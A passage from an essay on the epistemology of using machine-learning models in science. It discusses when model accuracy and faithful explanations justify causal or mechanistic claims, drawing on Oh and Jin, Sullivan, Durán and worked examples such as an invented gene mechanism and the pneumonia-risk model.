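A chemist might lose 1 unit on a wasted laboratory test and gain 50 from a new antibiotic, so any chance of success above 2 per cent justifies the test. The chemist could reasonably test all 1,000 patterns straight away. For a hospital deciding whom to send home, the figures might be reversed, with a gain of 1 unit when a patient avoids an unnecessary stay and a loss of 50 when someone who needed care is sent home. The hospital would need to be 98 per cent sure, so even the patterns that passed both tests wouldn't qualify.

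The same pattern can be acceptable for one user and dangerous for another. Caruana notes that the original pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers. They want to know how many patients with asthma will die under the care hospitals actually give, and the model predicts this correctly. An insurer should check the model again only if hospitals change how they treat these patients. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care, so for the doctor the pattern is an error.

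Assessors can reduce the bias against surprises by also testing some of the results that agree with theory, since these can depend on shortcuts too. A heatmap that highlights the lungs would have reassured most doctors, even if the network's answer depended on a marker in the corner of the image. Assessors can also record each surprise they reject, along with the reason and the result that would change their minds. For instance, the lower risk for patients with chest pain would deserve another look if it persisted among patients who had received the same care as everyone else.

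## Judging what the agreement entitles one to claim

Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation, however good, can't by themselves justify a conclusion about the world, such as that a certain gene helps a drug to work. Scientists will want to draw such a conclusion when a network predicts well at new hospitals, direct changes to its inputs confirm the explanation of the network, and its features match the theory far more often than random features do.

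### The same outputs from different steps

Scientists check reliability by comparing a model's outputs with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing an explanation of the model with the model itself. Neither comparison uses information about the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes, its mechanism and what would have happened under other conditions. A model could therefore pass both and still reach its answers through a process unlike the one that produces the outcomes.

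An invented gene is active when exactly one of two proteins, A and B, is present. A "subtracting" network starts with 1 if either protein is present and subtracts 1 if both are. An "adding" network detects A without B and B without A separately, then adds the results.

| A | B | Any present | Both present | Subtracting network | Only A | Only B | Adding network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
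| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks agree in every case, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart. But faithful explanations of them suggest different biology. The subtracting network suggests that either protein switches the gene on, and that the two join together on the gene to switch it off. The adding network suggests that each protein stops the other from attaching to the gene. Improving the networks or the explanations wouldn't settle the matter, but biologists could test these ideas by checking whether anything is attached to the gene when both proteins are present.

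### Three ways to be misled

Oh and Jin work through three cases, starting with the easiest to catch. The chest X-ray networks that relied on markers beside the lungs failed at new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis. The explanations were faithful, but they presented the markers the same way as the lungs. People could tell that the markers were irrelevant only if they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

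A confound can also hold in every population that researchers can test. Suppose that staff at every hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on position will then give the same answers as one that relies on the disease. Testing at another hospital would not distinguish the two networks, because position predicts disease there too. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They would have to create it by adding signs of disease to a healthy patient's image, or look for a ward that positions everyone alike. Either way, they need to know something about the disease or the hospital beforehand.

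This case is a good argument for post hoc assessment, although Oh and Jin don't present it as one. A faithful explanation would show that the network relies on position, and a radiologist would know that position isn't a disease. Comparing the explanation with medical knowledge can expose a fault that no amount of testing on new patients would reveal.

In the last case, the model predicts perfectly and relies on nothing spurious, but its mechanism may still differ from the real one, as with the invented gene. Suppose one biologist's network happens to match the real mechanism and a colleague's does not. Both would have equally good predictions and equally faithful explanations, but only the first would have a true belief about the mechanism. Oh and Jin conclude that the first biologist is merely lucky and doesn't have knowledge.

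This conclusion is right about the choice between the two mechanisms, but prediction can still support both. A healthy person can test positive for a disease, yet a positive test is still evidence of it, because sick people test positive more often. Similarly, if biologists start with four equally likely mechanisms and two of them couldn't produce the observed pattern, the probability of each remaining one rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Better prediction can't raise either probability further, because the remaining two mechanisms predict the same thing.

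Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) are more optimistic in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* The no-miracles argument holds that the approximate truth of scientific theories best explains their predictive success. Rowbottom and his co-authors argue that a version of it applies to AI systems such as AlphaFold 2, whose success may come from accurately representing critical aspects of the world. The argument is most persuasive when a model succeeds where a shortcut would probably fail, as when Pangu-Weather's simulated hurricane decayed in air without humidity, and weak when the test cases closely resemble the training data.

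### Building the structure in

One reply to Oh and Jin is that modellers can restrict training to networks that share the known causal organisation of the phenomenon. An epidemiologist could build a network that moves people only from susceptible to infected to removed, and let it learn the rates from data. A faithful explanation of this network would describe something real about epidemics.

Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that the epidemiologist built the knowledge into the network. The restriction is a claim about the phenomenon, and the epidemiologist needs independent grounds for it. The restriction also leaves part of the mechanism unspecified. The network has to pass people from group to group in the right order, but it might calculate the infection rate from the day of the week instead of from how people meet. The epidemiologist could prevent this by specifying every detail,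 but then the network would have nothing left to learn.

Researchers can still learn from such restrictions by comparing rival ones, for example by training one network in which immunity lasts for life and another in which it fades. If the second consistently forecast new epidemics better, that would be evidence that immunity fades, provided the first hadn't just learnt its rates badly. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) goes further and proposes that restrictions motivated by theory can enable a network to represent its target, which generic deep networks struggle to do. This is compatible with Oh and Jin's argument, since the theory still comes from people.

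### How something could happen and how it does

A how-possibly explanation describes how a phenomenon could come about, and a how-actually explanation describes how it does. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Two types of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races, and empty squares represent vacant houses. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. When the coins stop moving, the board is segregated, even though a coin will stay where only 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type.

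The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism, but not that they do so in any real city. Researchers tested this only many years later and found limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its target.

Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits what scientists can understand from a neural network much more than its opacity does, and supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque. One, a skin-lesion classifier, has a strong link to its target because doctors already know a great deal about how melanomas look. Another, Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has a weaker link. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at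 routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly predicts which patients doctors decide to test.

The inference from agreement to theory is weakest for a network that predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers offered this accuracy as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence orientation. The theory predicts that gay people have facial features less typical of their sex. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

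Sullivan also uses the fact that different steps can give the same output to make the opposite point, that people can sometimes use the output without knowing the steps. A climate scientist can use a program's answer for 4! without knowing whether it calculated 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) or kept a running product of 1, 2, 6 and 24. Whether the steps matter depends on the question. How the networks calculate the invented gene's activity matters to someone who wants to know how the proteins control the gene, but not to someone who only needs to know when the gene is active.

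Sullivan agrees with Oh and Jin that a how-actually explanation needs evidence from outside the model, but they disagree about how-possibly explanations. Sullivan thinks a highly predictive network provides one once scientists understand in general terms how such networks work. Oh and Jin hold that even a faithful explanation only describes an instrument until scientists relate it to prior theory, to systems whose structure they know, or to a possible test. Sullivan's own example, Deep Patient, supports Oh and Jin's view. Schelling's model shows how segregation could *arise*, but Deep Patient shows only how it is possible to *predict* schizophrenia from medical records, and a doctor can't learn a possible cause of the disease from its accuracy.

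Oh and Jin also discuss Sullivan's later argument that a model can be useful without resembling its target, if scientists have a rule for translating facts about the model into claims about the world. A photographic negative, for example, has the wrong colours, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the right ones. Oh and Jin reply that a model's reliability doesn't provide this rule. People know the rule for a negative because they know how the camera and film produced it, but they often have to find the rule for a trained network by studying the phenomenon. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) instead compares machine-learning models with phenomenological models, as Termine and colleagues do.

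### Trusting a model without seeing inside it

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable system produced it, even if they don't trace how the algorithm reached it. They judge the system's reliability by its technical performance, the scientific practice around it and how research communities have come to accept it.

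For Durán, accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a system is reliable. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. As a control, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This shows that the original labels correlated with some difference between the photographs, but not that criminals have different faces. Durán argues that a wider set of indicators would mark the system as unreliable.

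Durán's position conflicts less with Oh and Jin's than it first appears to. Durán asks when people may believe an output, such as a predicted diagnosis. Oh and Jin agree that a good record can justify that belief without any knowledge of the mechanism, and deny only that the record justifies a claim about the mechanism. They also use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean the match between outputs and outcomes. Durán's version includes scientific practice and expert competence, so a comparison with domain theory could count towards a model's reliability as well as show its relevance to a field. The indicators can conflict, however, as they do for the criminal-face network, and an assessor then has to decide how much weight to give each.

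### When opacity matters

Beisbart (2026) notes that "opacity" can be an umbrella term for many difficulties or the name of one specific problem. For claims about the world, it helps to separate not knowing how a network learnt from not knowing what it learnt. Researchers can study either without the other. Some have measured how the information in each layer changes during training on an artificial task, but a physicist can learn nothing about particles from those measurements. The physicists who removed the information about a particle's mass from their data learnt what their network depended on without examining its training.

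Not knowing what a network learnt is more serious than not knowing how it learnt, which is often harmless. Until scientists know what it learnt, they can't look for evidence linking that to the phenomenon. Sullivan partly accepts this, and says that the high-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details. The difficulty is greatest when a network sorts unlabelled data and finds a group for which the field has no concept, as classical physics had none for quantum effects. Physicists could then describe the group in familiar terms and miss what is new about it.

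Opacity also matters less when scientists use a network only to find ideas. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. The mathematicians who proved the result about knots used a network for discovery, and their proof doesn't depend on it. A hospital that acts directly on a network's diagnosis has no separate justification for that diagnosis.

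Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that scientists can use explanation methods as exploratory tools to better understand what a model is a model of, generate hypotheses, and make causal inferences about complex systems. The last claim is the most doubtful. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that explanations reveal no causes without further assumptions. They also criticize Zednik and Boelsen for being vague about how the model connects with the phenomenon. The version published in 2022, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, more cautiously describes the methods as a way to refine the phenomenon under study and find starting points for further investigation.

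*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) was more positive about these methods than Oh and Jin are now. It argued that an explanation can advance science without being completely true, if scientists state its limits and test what it suggests. Its main example is a network that detected type 2 diabetes in stained sections of the pancreas. The best version focused on nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, but not on the insulin-making beta cells, which are central to most theories of the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that fat cells lay closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

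By the 2026 paper's standard, these measurements support a claim about where the fat cells are. They don't show that the fat cells harm their neighbours, which remains a hypothesis. Both papers require evidence from the world, but the earlier one gives explanation methods more credit for the resulting knowledge. In response to the worry about confirmation bias, Oh pointed out that human experts are biased too. That is true, but it's a reason to check experts' interpretations of networks more carefully.

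### What agreement with theory adds

Oh and Jin do not specify what would count as good corroboration. Domain theory is an obvious source, because it incorporates evidence from earlier experiments on the phenomenon. But it matters which claim a model's agreement with theory supports.

Suppose earlier experiments make it 80 per cent likely that proteins A and B join together on the gene, and that the only alternative is that they block each other. An assessor then finds that a network uses the subtracting steps, which match the joining mechanism. If networks are equally likely to use those steps whichever mechanism is real, the probability of joining stays at 80 per cent. If networks match the real mechanism 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 86 per cent. In both cases, most of the support for joining comes from the earlier experiments, and the assessor learns mainly that the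 network's steps resemble what biologists already believed.

In most fields, nobody knows how often networks match real mechanisms. Researchers could estimate the rate by training networks on simulated systems whose mechanisms they had chosen. The orbit experiments suggest that the rate would depend heavily on design, since changing how many past positions a network used made it more like Kepler's theory or more like Newton's. An estimate from one kind of network may therefore be a poor guide to another.

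Good corroboration must distinguish the proposed mechanism from its serious rivals. Observing what is attached to the gene would do this, but another accurate prediction of when the gene is active would not. The evidence should also be independent of the data and assumptions that produced the model, and as detailed as the claim it supports. An experiment showing that the gene needs protein A supports the claim that A is involved, but not the claim that A and B join on the gene.

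### Whether the reasoning is circular

A result can support a theory even if biologists need that theory to interpret the network, because using a theory's concepts isn't the same as assuming its conclusions. People who read a thermometer rely on the fact that liquids expand when they warm up, but they can still find that a room is colder than their theory of heating predicted. Similarly, an assessor needs the concept of a conserved position to ask whether the cancer-mutation classifier relies on conservation, but could still have found that it doesn't.

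Using a network's agreement with a theory as evidence for the theory is circular when the theory ensured that agreement, for instance because a team kept only the networks that agreed with the theory or because curators used the theory to label the data. A team also counts the same evidence twice if it trusts a network because the network agrees with the theory, and then trusts the theory more because a trustworthy network supports it.

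The network trained on dating photographs has a different weakness. Its result wasn't guaranteed, since it might have found no difference between the faces, but grooming could have produced the same result. Suppose the makers had a 90 per cent chance of finding features that seem to fit the hormone theory if the theory were true, and an 80 per cent chance if it were false and only grooming differed. Finding such features would then raise the theory's probability from 50 per cent to just 53 per cent. If standard photographs without grooming differences reduced the 80 per cent chance to 20 per cent, the same finding would raise the theory's probability from 50 per cent to 82 per cent. Changing the photographs would improve the evidence far more than making the network more accurate or easier to explain.

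### Known, derivable and new claims

The further evidence a claim needs depends on how well established it was before anyone trained the model. Biologists already knew that the factor CTCF binds to a particular DNA motif, and ChromBPNet's reliance on that motif is consistent with this. Only the claim about the network still needs proof, which direct changes to the DNA sequence can provide. Recovering known facts also helps test the explanation method, though success with strong, familiar motifs doesn't guarantee success with weak or unusual ones.

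Other claims follow from accepted theory although nobody has worked them out. Suppose a network's forecasts suggest that a town's epidemic will peak at the point an epidemiologist could calculate from the SIR model. The calculation gives a reason for the result that doesn't depend on the network, so the remaining step is to check whether the SIR model's assumptions hold in that town.

A new claim doesn't follow from existing theory, so it needs its own empirical evidence. For example, even if larger studies confirm the link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease, they will establish only an association. To show that the disease changes fragment length, researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as age or medication, and preferably follow the process by which dying cells release DNA. Agreement with existing theory can make a new claim more plausible, but it can't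 replace these steps.

### Choosing the wording

The table uses gene G, which no publication had linked to the drug, as an example of how the wording of a claim can change as evidence accumulates. Each row has a statement and the evidence that supports it.

| Evidence | What scientists may say |
|---|---|
| The network is accurate for new patients like those who will use it | "The network predicts who will respond to the drug in this population." |
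| Changing G in the inputs changes the predictions | "The network's predictions depend on the activity of G." |
| Known biology offers a route from G to the drug's action, and an experiment could test it | "G could affect how well the drug works." |
| G predicts the response in new groups of patients, without the network | "Patients with higher activity of G tend to respond better." |
| Switching G off in tumour cells makes the drug work less well | "G contributes to the drug's effect in these cells." |
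| Experiments confirm the steps between G and the drug's action, and studies in patients show that they matter there | "The drug works in patients partly through G." |

The third statement is a how-possibly explanation and the last is a how-actually one. "Consistent with theory" is safe to claim at almost any point, but it means little unless the writer also says which results would have been inconsistent. How sure scientists should be before making a stronger statement also depends on how people will use it. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when errors could cause more harm, scientists need both stronger outside validation and a more transparent model.

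Scientists don't have to work through the table in order. If a laboratory switches G off and the drug stops working, it can report that G matters in those cells, even if the network that led to the experiment was a poor predictor. Without the experiment, even a very accurate network wouldn't justify that claim.
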